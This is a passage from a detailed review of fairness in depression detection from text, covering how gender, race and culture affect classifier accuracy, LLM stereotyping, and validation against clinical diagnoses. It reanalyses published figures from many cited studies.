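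Their test favoured this approach. In the training data, 38% of women and 24% of men were depressed, but in the test data the shares were 29% and 30%. Any model that had learned to expect more depression among women was bound to lose accuracy on the test. In a population where women have higher rates, subtracting the effect of gender could lower accuracy.

Cho (2026), in *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, objects to treating sex and gender as "nuisance variables to be controlled away". The same signal can mean different things for different people. A phone that stays within a small area may indicate withdrawal, but it may also belong to a woman who moves between home, school and the shops while caring for others, and a model without that context would misinterpret her movements.

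The two sides are partly talking about different uses of gender. A model can use gender to raise or lower a person's starting score, as in the example of 57% and 41%, or to interpret a particular word. Cho's case is strongest for interpreting words. Adjusting the starting score is defensible when estimating how many people in a region are depressed, but in a tool that offers people help, it means a man needs to show more signs than a woman before anyone contacts him.

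There is little evidence on how much age and gender labels would help with text, either to set a person's starting score or to reinterpret their words. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* reports that adding demographic labels made no significant difference to its classifiers. But the CLPsych controls had been matched on estimated age and gender, so those labels could hardly have given anyone a more useful starting score, and the paper's simple linear model could not use them to reinterpret words.

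### Men and women on Reddit

Sherman, Harrigian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Gender*, looked for words whose link to depression differs between men and women. They identified gender from the tags, such as "Male" or "Female", that many users display beside their names in r/AskMen and r/AskWomen, rather than guessing it. They downloaded everything these 15,140 men and 11,241 women had posted on Reddit in 2019, and counted anyone who had posted in r/depression that year as depressed.

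The researchers used balanced samples of 721 depressed men with 820 controls and 613 depressed women with 712 controls. They deleted posts from r/depression and terms that disclose a mental health condition, then trained one classifier on men and another on women and tested each on both genders.

Both classifiers did better on men. One scored 0.770 on men and 0.702 on women, and the other scored 0.758 and 0.707. The gap changed little with the gender a classifier was trained on, so training a separate classifier for women did not close it. The distributions of scores suggested that the classifiers flagged too many women as depressed. A classifier trained on only one gender cannot have learned to use gender as a shortcut for depression. More likely, women without depression use more of the words that both classifiers treat as signs of it.

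The gap is uncertain, though, because the test sets held only about 310 men and 265 women, which puts the margin of error on a difference of 0.07 at about 0.07 or 0.08. Both classifiers were tested on the same people, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. Labeling errors may also explain some of the gap. If a tenth of the female controls and a twentieth of the male controls were depressed but had never posted in r/depression, and these errors were random, they would lower the women's score by about 0.015 more than the men's.

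Next, the researchers compared the weights that the two classifiers gave to the 50,967 features they shared. Many agreed. "Sleep", "alone" and "my" pointed to depression in both sexes, while "wedding" and "fun" pointed away from it. Others differed:

- "My mum" pointed to depression in men and away from it in women, and "my son" did the reverse.
- "Gay" pointed away from depression in men and towards it in women.
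- "Trump" pointed to depression in women and made little difference for men.
- Words about money pointed slightly towards depression in women and away from it in men.

Sherman and colleagues speculate about the reasons, such as closer ties with relatives of the same gender, or women's lower pay. Each classifier learned from little more than a thousand people and used tens of thousands of features, so two classifiers trained on different halves of the men would probably disagree about some words as well. The researchers did not include such a test in their comparison. They leave open whether gender is a true confounder, meaning that it affects both how people write and whether they are depressed, because observing people's posts cannot settle the question.

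### Signs that models miss in men

Newer studies find that software often misses men's distress. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) tested dictionaries, trained classifiers and LLMs on 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where people tag each post with their own mood. The study, which covers emotions rather than depression, counted how often the programs' results contradicted the writers' tags. The programs were not given the writers' gender. In all 18 comparisons of overall sentiment, dictionaries and trained classifiers mistook positive posts for negative ones, or the reverse, significantly more often for men. The LLMs also did worse on men.

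Human readers show a similar gap. In a separate set of 1,001 short descriptions of events, readers misjudged the emotion in 27.8% of cases when the writer was a man and 23.6% when the writer was a woman. Software trained on labels from such readers could also misjudge men's emotions more often.

To see how this affects research, Smirnov and colleagues calculated how much more emotion a program would find in one group than in another if both felt the same. If it misses an emotion in 30% of women's posts and 37% of men's (invented figures), it finds 0.70 / 0.63 = 1.11 times as much in women. The excess was above 10% for 48% of the combinations of program and mood, and "lonely" was among the moods with the largest excess. These figures compare an all-female group with an all-male one. If one group is 60% women and the other 40%, the excess in the invented example is only about 2%.

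According to *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*, an early Twitter index of depression by De Choudhury and colleagues put women's rate at 1.5 times men's, compared with 1.3 times in surveys. Researchers linked the higher ratio to women's greater emotional expressiveness.

In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) tested depression detection directly, using transcripts of 186 clinical interviews instead of posts. A fine-tuned language model found 39% of the depressed men and 53% of the depressed women. The LLM GPT-4o-mini found 74% and 81% after seeing one labelled example. It also wrongly flagged about 36% of the men without depression, against 23% of the women, so not every model errs by flagging too many women. The sample included only 19 depressed men, so each one changes the detection rate for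 men by about five percentage points.

Attempts to reduce the gap between men and women had mixed effects. Worst-group loss, which concentrates training on whichever group the model currently handles worst, raised sensitivity (the share of depressed people found) to 73% for men and 82% for women, with little change in balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity). Another method penalised differences between the groups and brought their sensitivities closer together, but balanced accuracy fell to 0.56 for men and 0.59 for women, not far above chance. Giving GPT-4o-mini three examples instead of one closed the gap in sensitivity, mainly because it found fewer of the depressed women, 71% instead of 81%.

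Age has had less attention than gender. Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, had language models judge symptom severity from short spoken answers in English, Spanish and Dutch. Even with balanced data, age consistently affected performance more than gender, whose effect varied by model. In the full Dutch data, people with severe symptoms were on average eight years younger than the rest, a difference a classifier could use to predict severity if the groups were not balanced.

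### How much of the survey gap is real

The calculations with survey rates all assume that the surveys measure depression equally well in men and women. Walther (2025) argues in *Gender-biased diagnosis and treatment of depression* that doctors miss depression in men because men seek help less and because the standard criteria centre on inward symptoms such as sadness, while depressed men may show aggression, risk-taking or substance abuse.

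The first reason should not affect a survey that samples people at random, but it does affect data sets built from self-reported diagnoses. In the 2021–2023 survey, 43.0% of females with depression had received therapy in the past year, compared with 33.2% of males. If people who disclose a diagnosis resemble those in therapy, the survey's female-to-male ratio of 1.58 would rise to about 2.05, and a model that uses only gender would do better on such data than the surveys alone suggest.

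The second reason affects the surveys too. In *The Experience of Symptoms of Depression in Men vs Women*, Martin and colleagues (2013) reanalysed a national US survey using a scale that added symptoms such as anger attacks, substance abuse and risk-taking to the traditional ones. By this scale, 30.6% of men and 33.3% of women were depressed, a difference that could be due to chance. At those rates, a model that used only gender to predict depression would be right about 51% of the time.

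In PsychiatryOnline's *Do Men Experience Depression Differently From Women?* (2013), Darrel Regier, then research director of the American Psychiatric Association, objected that nobody had shown the added symptoms to be equivalent to depression. Men may have more substance use disorders and women more depression. The scale is also very broad. It classes about a third of adults as depressed, whereas 20.6% of adults in the interview survey had met the DSM-5 criteria at any point in their lives. Later evidence is mixed. The DSM-5-TR now describes differences in how men and women experience depression, according to *Further Validation Study of the Gender-Specific Binary Depression Screening Version (GIDS-15)*. But in *Masculine depression and acute mental health burden*, depressed men scored no higher than depressed women on a scale of supposedly male symptoms.

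The true ratio is probably lower than 1.89, but nobody knows by how much. Text classifiers can't be used to find out, because their labels are based on the same criteria. If those criteria do miss some depressed men, matching on gender will not help, because the missed men will be in the control group and the classifier will learn to treat their anger and drinking as signs that a person is not depressed.

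## Unequal accuracy across race and culture

The main Twitter data sets for depression include few people of colour, especially Hispanic users, so developers have few people from these groups to train a classifier on and even fewer to test it with. In *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze measured how much a depression classifier's accuracy varies with race, and knew of no earlier study that had done so.

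Nobody knows what the racial make-up of a representative group of depressed users would be. The researchers used two US surveys. One, based on the PHQ-9, found no significant difference in depression rates between racial groups, while the other, based on interviews, found a rate 1.25 times as high among White adults as among Black, Hispanic and Asian adults. When Amir and colleagues ran classifiers over social media posts in 2019, they estimated that Black and Hispanic people were more likely to be depressed than White people. Black and Hispanic people are less likely to receive treatment for depression, so fewer of them may have a diagnosis to report. Label errors that differ by race can widen or hide a measured gap in accuracy.

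### Two Twitter data sets

The researchers used 475 users with depression from the CLPsych collection, all with at least 100 tweets, and 475 controls. They also used the Multi-Task Learning collection, which has 1,400 users in each group. Neither collection records race, so they used a program to predict it from the words in each person's tweets. The program sorted users into four categories (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and was 82.3% accurate in its own tests. The researchers kept only users whose race and gender it predicted with more than 95% confidence. So few of these were Asian, Black or Hispanic that the researchers combined them into one group, people of colour.

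They then trained a simple linear classifier on word counts, embeddings, word categories and topics, and repeated the training 100 times on random resamples of the users. The table gives the average F1.

| Group | CLPsych | Multi-Task Learning |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 |

Each data set has one group with a very low score, but the group differs. Women of colour had the lowest score on CLPsych and the highest on Multi-Task Learning. If the classifier had trouble with the way women of colour write about depression, its scores for them should have been low on both data sets. The reversal suggests that much of each gap comes from which few people were in the data, and the CLPsych training set contained no Hispanic men.

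The margins of error reported with these scores are small, between 0.002 and 0.035, but they apply to the average of 100 runs on the same few people. The largest, for men of colour in CLPsych, implies that a single run typically landed about 0.18 from the average. None of the margins accounts for how the scores might change with a different small group of users.

F1 also rises with the share of people in a group who are depressed, and the organisers had not matched the controls on race, so that share could differ between racial groups. A classifier with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.80 for everyone would have an F1 of 0.80 in a group where half the people are depressed and 0.44 in a group where one in ten is. The equalised odds gap avoids this problem because it compares groups on how often the classifier flags depressed people and how often it wrongly flags others. Averaged over pairs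 of groups, the gap was 0.21 on CLPsych and 0.13 on Multi-Task Learning. When groups are very small, some gap appears by chance even if the classifier treats everyone alike.

Guessing race from the same tweets that the depression classifier reads could also distort the comparison, so the researchers tried splitting each person's tweets in two, using one half to guess race and the other to detect depression. For 622 CLPsych users, they also guessed race from names, which they obtained with the organisers' permission. The classifier still tended to perform worse for people of colour, but the differences were largest under the 95% confidence rule used for the main results, which favours people whose vocabulary is most typical of their group. In the published abstract, the researchers wrote that performance "differs" for under-represented groups, where the preprint had "systematically differs".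 The softer wording fits the results, since the group with the worst performance was not the same in the two data sets.

### More data and better-balanced data

The researchers tested whether the shortage of data caused the gaps by training classifiers on equal numbers of people from each group and gradually adding more. Accuracy improved for every group, but the classifiers still made more mistakes on people of colour, even with equal numbers from each group. Accuracy for people of colour kept rising after the researchers had run out of users of colour to add and were adding only White users, so at least some signs of depression carry over between groups.

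They then rebalanced the Multi-Task Learning data to match each of two surveys' estimates of who is depressed, and separately to give all four groups equal numbers. The two survey versions gave nearly the same results, so the table shows only the version based on interviews.

| Group | All users | Balanced to the interview survey | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
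| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

With equal numbers, the gap between White men and men of colour shrank from 0.38 to 0.20. The score for White men fell by 0.15 and the score for men of colour rose by only 0.03, so more than four fifths of the narrowing came from the classifier getting worse for White men. If half the people in each group were depressed, flagging everyone would score 0.67, and the classifier's scores for White men and White women were then barely higher. The equalised odds gap fell only from 0.13 to 0.12.

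Balancing the data to match the survey raised F1 by 0.11 for men of colour and lowered it by 0.09 for White men. The general loss of accuracy probably came from discarding users, since a collection can be balanced without new people only by dropping some from the larger groups or counting some from the smaller ones repeatedly. The researchers think work can continue on existing data if developers balance it, but that new, more representative collections would be better. They doubt that searching for self-reported diagnoses can produce such collections, because cultural attitudes affect who is willing to report one.

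### Topics linked to the errors

Aguirre and Dredze (2021), in *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, looked at what the misclassified users in the same two collections were tweeting about. They used a topic model to sort the words into 50 topics and calculated an error rate for each topic $c$:

$$\hat{E}(c) = \frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{misclassified}} q_{ic}}{\sum_{i} q_{ic}},$$

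where $q_{ic}$ is the share of user $i$'s text that belongs to the topic. If three users devote 30%, 10% and 10% of their tweets to football and the classifier is wrong only about the first, the error rate for football is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

Talk of school and sports was typical of controls in all four race and gender groups. Talk of mental health was typical of the depression group among White women, White men and women of colour, but not among men of colour. Their depression group stood out for tweets about the boy bands One Direction and 5 Seconds of Summer.

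The One Direction topic had an error rate of 0.95 for men of colour, compared with 0.16 for White men, 0.09 for White women and 0.02 for women of colour. Aguirre and Dredze conclude that topics common in the depression group but unrelated to depression mislead the classifier. That explanation fits false alarms better than it fits this case. Among men of colour, 99.7% of the One Direction talk came from the depression group. If the two figures cover the same users, nearly all of that talk came from depressed men the classifier had missed, even though the topic should have raised their scores. More likely, both figures reflect a few very active fan accounts in a tiny group.

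The classifier's error rate on a topic made up of African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken mainly by Black Americans, was 0.58 for women of colour in CLPsych and 0.25 or less for the other groups. Aguirre and Dredze suggest that the data contained too few examples of the dialect and that the classifier gave it too much weight. That is plausible, but the classifier did so badly on women of colour in CLPsych that almost any topic would have a high error rate for them.

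The topic model also exposed mistakes in the guessed demographics. The dialect turned up among users labelled as White women, and Spanish among users labelled as White men. Aguirre and Dredze call for data sets in which people state their own race and gender.

### A marker that works for White users

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) used data from Facebook users in the United States who stated their race, filled in the PHQ-9 and agreed to share their status updates. The researchers paired Black and White participants of similar age and gender, which left 868 people, 76% of them women.

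Rai and colleagues paid particular attention to "I", "me" and "my", the best-known language marker of depression. Psychologists have taken heavy use of these words as a sign of inward-focused attention, which may help cause or prolong depression. Rai's team cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Holtzman and colleagues as robust evidence that use of these pronouns correlates with depression.

Across all the Facebook users, people with more symptoms of depression used "I" more, and people with fewer symptoms used "we" and "our" more. White participants used "I" more as their PHQ-9 scores rose, but Black participants used it at the same rate whether they had few symptoms or many. Black participants also used "I" more overall than White participants, so a classifier that treats the word as a sign of depression would raise Black users' scores in general without identifying which of them are depressed.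 Use of "I" varied about as much from person to person in both groups, so a lack of variation among Black participants can't explain the missing link.

There were already signs of this in the Twitter data. In *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, first-person pronouns did not distinguish depressed users from controls among people of colour in the CLPsych dataset, or among men of colour in the Multi-Task Learning dataset. Anger words and swearing were more common in the depression group only among White users in Multi-Task Learning, and were not more common for any racial group in CLPsych. This evidence was weak because real differences are harder to detect in small groups, and because the pronoun measure combined "I" and "we", which moved in opposite directions in the Facebook results.

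Rai and colleagues also identified 23 topics of negative emotion that were linked to PHQ-9 scores in the whole sample. For five of them, the link depended on race. White participants with higher scores wrote more about not belonging, self-criticism, worthlessness, feeling like an anxious outsider, and despair, but Black participants with higher scores did not. For the other 18 topics, the link did not differ significantly between the groups.

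Finally, they trained some models on text from White participants only, and others on a similar amount of text from Black participants only, to predict PHQ-9 scores. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores for people not in the training data, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Input to the model | Trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
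|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases, word categories and topics | White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Phrases, word categories and topics | Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT embeddings | White users | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT embeddings | Black users | 0.161 | 0.058 |

A correlation of 0.392 means the predictions account for about 15% of the variation in White users' scores, while a correlation of 0.132 means they account for less than 2% among Black users. With 434 people in each group, chance could not plausibly produce a difference this large. More surprisingly, training on Black users worked better for White users (0.204) than for Black users (0.126), but that difference could be chance.

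### Why the models failed for Black users

A shortage of data cannot fully explain the lower accuracy for Black users, because about the same amount of text produced a much better model for White users. More text might still help. If the signs of depression are weaker in Black users' posts, a model needs more examples to learn them, and 434 people is a small training set for a model that uses thousands of phrases.

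Black users may express depression differently. Rai and colleagues suggest that signs of it could appear in word categories they did not examine, or in features such as tone and speed of speech, which written posts don't capture. Unexamined words are a less convincing explanation, because the model trained on Black users could use any phrase of up to three words and still found very little.

Stigma would explain why Black participants' posts showed so few signs of depression. Earlier research that Rai and colleagues cite found that depressed people hold back negative emotions if their community looks down on mental illness. The five topics that failed to indicate depression in Black participants concern worthlessness, despair and not fitting in, which someone in that position would avoid posting about.

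How people use Facebook could have the same effect. Relatives, neighbours and workmates often read status updates, so people may express their feelings elsewhere. Rai and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to speech or to writing outside social media. Junias and colleagues, who used transcripts of clinical interviews, found a hint that they do not. Given one labelled example, GPT-4o-mini had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 for African American participants and 0.66 for White participants. Only nine of the African American participants were depressed, and an interview about distress draws out things that people may leave out of status updates. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that depression does not show in Black people's language at all.

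The PHQ-9 might also be less accurate for Black participants. If they all under-reported their symptoms by about the same amount, the correlations within the group would not change, but random error in their answers would lower the correlations. The measured correlation would then equal the true one multiplied by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, which is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. For random error alone to cut the correlation from 0.392 to 0.132, reliability among Black participants would have to be (0.132 / 0.392)² ≈ 0.11 times that among White participants. Even at the ends of both margins of error that most favour this explanation, it would have to be about half as high. A questionnaire that unreliable would hardly be usable, so measurement error probably explains only a small part of the gap.

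Stigma and platform habits seem the best explanations, but nobody has tested them against each other. Doing so would require posts, private conversation and a clinician's assessment from the same people.

### Users outside the West

Most research on how people write about mental health online draws on Western users, as Rai, Shelat and colleagues (2024) note in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Mental Health Expressions on Social Media*, a study of Reddit users in India. Loveys, Torrez and colleagues note in *Cross-cultural differences in language markers of depression online* that developers of depression classifiers rarely consider culture. They compared the language of 1,593 people with self-reported depression on the peer support site 7 Cups of Tea.

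Abdelkadir, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models*, tested how well classifiers trained on standard Twitter data work on English-language users from seven countries. To find depressed users, they searched geotagged tweets from 2015 to 2022 for phrases such as "I am depressed", and assigned each user to the country where that person had posted most. Two annotators then read 1,556 of the 16,112 candidates and accepted 267 as sincere. Most of the rest were using "depressed" loosely, for example about a football result. The team added 264 controls from the same countries who had not used the phrases.

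They trained two kinds of classifier, a word-based one and MentalLongformer, a neural network that can process long inputs and was pre-trained on mental health text. They trained each on either CLPsych or a larger Twitter collection that Shen and colleagues published in 2017. The table gives MentalLongformer's results.

| Country | Depressed users | Sensitivity, trained on CLPsych | Sensitivity, trained on Shen's data | F1, trained on Shen's data |
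|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 31 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| United States | 64 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| South Africa | 35 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Philippines | 58 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| India | 19 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Nigeria | 15 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

When trained on the CLPsych data, the network detected 45% of depressed users in the three Western countries (the Global North, in the United Nations classification the researchers used) and 17% in the other four (the Global South). When trained on Shen's data, it detected 90% and 48%. Abdelkadir and colleagues conclude that depression classifiers do not generalise globally, and that all of theirs performed poorly on Nigeria and India. But in the last column, India's F1 is second only to the United Kingdom's. Nigeria has 15 depressed users, so each one changes its sensitivity by about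 7 percentage points.

Sensitivity is also only half of the picture. The positive predictive value follows from the sensitivity $R$ and the F1:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{F_1 \times R}{2R - F_1}.$$

The network trained on Shen's data had an overall F1 of 0.68 in the Global North, which gives a positive predictive value of 0.55. It flagged 126 of the 140 depressed users there (90%), along with about 105 controls. If each region had about as many controls as depressed users, that was 75% of the controls. In the Global South, where its F1 was 0.56, the network flagged 48% of the depressed users and, on the same assumption, about 24% of the controls. It was slightly better at telling the two groups apart in the Global South, so a different cut-off for each region would probably close most of the gap in sensitivity.

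The CLPsych version did lose some of its ability to distinguish depressed users from controls in the Global South. By the same calculation, it flagged 45% of depressed users and 10% of controls in the Global North, against 17% and about 5% in the Global South. The word-based classifier trained on CLPsych is harder to assess because the paper's regional and country figures do not match. Its regional sensitivities are 0.47 for the Global North and 0.17 for the Global South, but the country figures average 0.55 and 0.33.

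The researchers read tweets from Nigeria and the Philippines to find out why the word-based classifier trained on Shen's data made errors. Words such as "god", "life" and "love" were among the most common for Nigerian and Indian users, while "work", "day" and "time" ranked high in the Western countries. Some users also switched between English and another language within a post, and Twitter's language filter had not removed these posts. One Filipino user wrote in English about feeling worthless and dead inside, then continued in Tagalog, and the model misclassified that person.

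Some of the remaining difference may come from how the researchers built the test set. People in the training data had reported a diagnosis of depression, but some people in the test set had only said sincerely that they were depressed. The search phrases came from earlier cross-cultural research, but people in some countries may use different ones. Only about 1% of tweets are geotagged, and people who turn location on may be unusual. Other researchers cannot easily check any of this. According to GroupLens' page for sharing the data, *Twitter Cross-Cultural Depression Dataset 2024*, the university was still looking for an ethical way to release it that would protect the users' identities.

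Culture is even harder to isolate in comparisons between languages. *MATCHA*, the paper that introduced the Weibo data set, compares Weibo users with English-speaking Twitter users on when they posted, which symptoms they mentioned and which life events they described. On several measures, users with different disorders on the same platform were more alike than users with the same disorder on different platforms. The paper notes that its comparison cannot separate culture from language, platform, sampling or the different classifiers used to detect symptoms in Chinese and English. A classifier trained on one platform and used on the other would face all of these differences, whatever their cause. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025), a review, notes that much work with LLMs still relies on English data, such as one widely used set of clinical interviews.

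### Language models that know who is writing

LLMs are trained on far more text by people of every background than any depression data set contains, but they also learn stereotypes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, tested ten LLMs and some smaller BERT-style models on eight mental health data sets. Most of the texts came from Reddit, and the researchers did not know who had written them. They therefore made 60 versions of each text, with prompts that attributed it to different writers, such as a Black female youth or a Muslim man from Saudi Arabia. Because the text stayed the same, any change in a model's answer came from the description of the writer.

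An example in the paper is a post about a conflict with the writer's mother over money, attributed to a Black female youth. The model's reasoning includes the conflict, but also treats being Black, female and young as further grounds for predicting stress. Survey findings conflict on whether depression rates differ by race, so a model has no sound basis for adjusting its predictions of depression in this way.

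The size of the effect depended on the task. On a scale where 0 means the description made no difference to error rates, GPT-4 scored 10.1 when classifying emails by cancer patients for depression, 10.5 when sorting Reddit posts into five categories, one of them depression, and 38.8 on Reddit posts about stress. MentalRoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on mental health text, scored 28.0, 13.4 and 8.0 on the same tasks. Larger LLMs generally had smaller gaps than smaller ones. Averaged over all eight data sets, the models tested in detail did fairly well on gender and age and less well on religion and nationality. The LLMs are all more than two years old, and GPT-4 was given only 200 texts from most of the data sets, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

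Wang and colleagues then tried four kinds of prompt meant to reduce the bias. The most effective was an instruction to the model to check its answer for bias and adjust it. For GPT-4, this cut the gap from 38.2 to 31.6 on the stress posts, and by 13% and 18% on two other data sets, without lowering F1. None of the three data sets was about depression.

A developer could remove this particular bias by not telling the model who wrote the text, but posts also contain clues to the writer's identity. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) collected more than four million judgements from 19 LLMs on tasks other than depression. All 19 rated the same sentence as angrier when it was written in African American Vernacular English than in Standard American English, and 18 rated it as more toxic. In a separate test with names, 18 of the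 19 rated people with Asian names as less confident and less sociable. Anger, low confidence and withdrawal all feature in attempts to detect depression from text, so an LLM that fills in a symptom questionnaire from someone's posts, or labels posts for training a classifier, could carry these stereotypes into its scores. Törnberg did not test whether this happens.

Telling the model about the writer can also reduce bias, at least in the model's replies. In *Can AI Relate* (2024), GPT-4's answers to people seeking mental health support reflected biases found in human peer support, and prompts that accounted for the person's demographics reduced those biases. *Mental Health Equity in LLMs* (2025) reports that its two prompting methods cut bias by 66% to 94% in what four LLMs wrote about mental health. Neither study measured how accurately a model recognises depression, and a model with an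 even-handed tone could still miss more depressed people in one group than in another.

Junias and colleagues did measure recognition when they tried to narrow racial gaps, but they used clinical interviews. Only 21 White, nine African American and three Hispanic participants were depressed. Their fine-tuned version of MentalRoBERTa initially found 71% of the depressed White participants, 46% of the African Americans and none of the Hispanics. Training that focused on the worst-served group raised recognition to 74% for African Americans and 88% for Hispanics. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.78 for Hispanic participants but fell from 0.75 to 0.65 for White participants. Three quarters of the Hispanic participants the retrained model flagged were not depressed.

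With a second method, which penalised differences between the groups during training, the model reached a sensitivity of between 98% and 100% for all three by flagging almost everybody. Its balanced accuracy was about 0.57 in every group.

GPT-4o-mini initially showed a different pattern, performing best for African American participants. Rewording its prompt, adding an instruction to treat people equally and showing it more labelled examples did not reliably reduce the racial gaps. Combining five examples with the fairness instruction produced the smallest gaps. Sensitivity then differed by 14 percentage points between African American and White participants, compared with 26 for the plain prompt with one example, and did not differ between Hispanic and White participants. But balanced accuracy fell for all three groups, from 0.84 to 0.74 for African American participants, from 0.69 to 0.62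 for Hispanic participants and from 0.66 to 0.62 for White participants.

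## What a score means when checked against diagnoses and real rates

Most published accuracy figures come from test users labelled in the same way as the training users. Di Cara (2023), in *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, reviewed 164 papers and found 119 data sets described well enough to analyse. Only 16 contained independent information about the users' mental health. For the other 103, researchers had searched for keywords or phrases. Researchers can only tell whether a classifier detects illness, or just the rule used to label its data, by testing it on people whose condition was established by other means.

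### Proxy labels tested on patients

The most direct test of this kind studied schizophrenia rather than depression, but it used the same sorts of proxy label. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) built three data sets of Twitter users. The first contained 861 followers of a schizophrenia support organisation's account, and the second contained 412 people who had reported a diagnosis. For the third, two psychiatrists read each self-report along with the ten posts on either side of it and kept the 153 people whose reports they judged genuine. The controls were random Twitter users with similar numbers of posts and followers.

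A fourth data set came from Facebook or Twitter archives donated by 88 patients whom clinicians had diagnosed with schizophrenia and 55 healthy volunteers screened for psychiatric disorders. The researchers trained a model on each data set, using common words and phrases and LIWC categories, and set aside 20 patients and 9 volunteers to test all four models. The table also gives each model's AUC in cross-validation, which means training repeatedly on most of a data set and testing on the rest.

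| Trained on | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, patient test | Patients flagged | Volunteers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of a support account | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 9 |
| Self-reported diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 of 20 | 7 of 9 |
| Self-reports checked by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 of 20 | 8 of 9 |
| Diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 of 20 | 1 of 9 |

The model that scored best on its own data did worst on patients. Its AUC was 0.20, meaning it ranked a healthy volunteer above a patient in four out of five pairs. It associated schizophrenia with words such as "mental health", "illness" and "help", which are common among people who follow a support organisation, including carers, charities and clinicians. It flagged one volunteer who had joked about being mentally ill for using a phone in day mode. It also associated swearing with being healthy, so it missed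 a patient who swore a lot. The model trained on checked self-reports missed a patient who posted mainly about travel and hobbies.

With only 29 test users, the margin of error is about 0.15 for the AUC of 0.82 and about 0.23 for the AUCs of 0.38 and 0.51. The test is therefore too small to show whether the psychiatrists' checking helped, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the model trained on patients and the one trained on followers.

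The platforms also differed. All three proxy data sets came from Twitter, but 99% of the posts in the patient data came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues considered the two sources comparable because their word embeddings had a cosine similarity (1 is the maximum) of 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers. That measure is too coarse to show that the platforms are comparable, because a similar comparison gave 0.98 between the self-report data and the patient data, and the model trained on self-reports still failed.

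The patient-trained model also had advantages. Its test users came from the same recruitment effort as its training users, so the 0.82 was not externally validated. Patients were also more likely than volunteers to have donated Facebook data (73 of 88, against 32 of 55), and a model that used only the platform to tell the two groups apart would have an AUC of about 0.62 on this data set. The experiment is strong evidence that a high score on proxy labels doesn't guarantee a good result on patients, but weaker evidence about how much accuracy falls when the platform stays the same.

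### Facebook posts and medical records

*Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) used diagnosis codes from medical records to identify depression, rather than proxy labels from social media. The researchers approached 11,224 patients in a city emergency department. Of these, 2,903 agreed to share their medical records and social media data, and 1,175 were able to log in to Facebook. The records of 176 contained a code for depression, and 114 of those people had written at least 500 words on Facebook before the code first appeared. The researchers compared each of them with five patients who had no such code, using only posts from before the same date. After one exclusion, the sample was 683 people.

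A model using words, phrases and topics had an AUC of 0.69 in cross-validation. Age, sex and race alone gave 0.57, and the length and frequency of posts gave 0.59. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.69 means that one cut-off would correctly classify about 64% of the depressed patients and about 64% of the others. In a smaller group of 307 patients with enough text in every period, posts from the six months before diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72. The AUC was 0.62 when the researchers excluded posts from the last three months.

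Eichstaedt and colleagues describe this accuracy as similar to that of screening questionnaires. The questionnaire results come from a separate study by Noyes and colleagues, who checked the answers of 1,551 older adults against their insurance claims. Medical records are a poor standard for judging a questionnaire, because a depressed person it flags counts as a false alarm if no doctor has diagnosed them. Facebook posts and questionnaires agree with medical records to a similar degree, in two quite different populations, but this doesn't mean that they detect depression equally well. Questionnaires do much better when checked against clinical interviews.

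A code could also reflect a patient's own account of past depression, without any assessment by a clinician. The researchers left out 40 potential controls with related diagnoses, such as bipolar disorder, and 36 who took antidepressants but had no depression code. These exclusions make the controls less likely to be depressed, but they also remove people whom a real screening service would find hard to classify. Of the 176 patients with depression, 49 had no Facebook text from before their diagnosis.

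About 70% of Eichstaedt and colleagues' sample was Black, and heavier use of "I" and "me" still predicted a diagnosis after they controlled for race. This is hard to reconcile with Rai and colleagues' finding that such words did not track depression scores among Black Facebook users. But the two studies measured depression differently, and Eichstaedt and colleagues did not report results for Black patients separately.

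*Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness* (2020) reports a more favourable result, using Facebook text and images from people with clinically confirmed diagnoses. Its models could distinguish people with schizophrenia-spectrum or mood disorders from healthy volunteers more than a year before their first psychiatric hospitalisation. However, people admitted to a psychiatric hospital are more severely ill than most people with depression, and "mood disorders" covers more than depression.

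### Tweets and questionnaires

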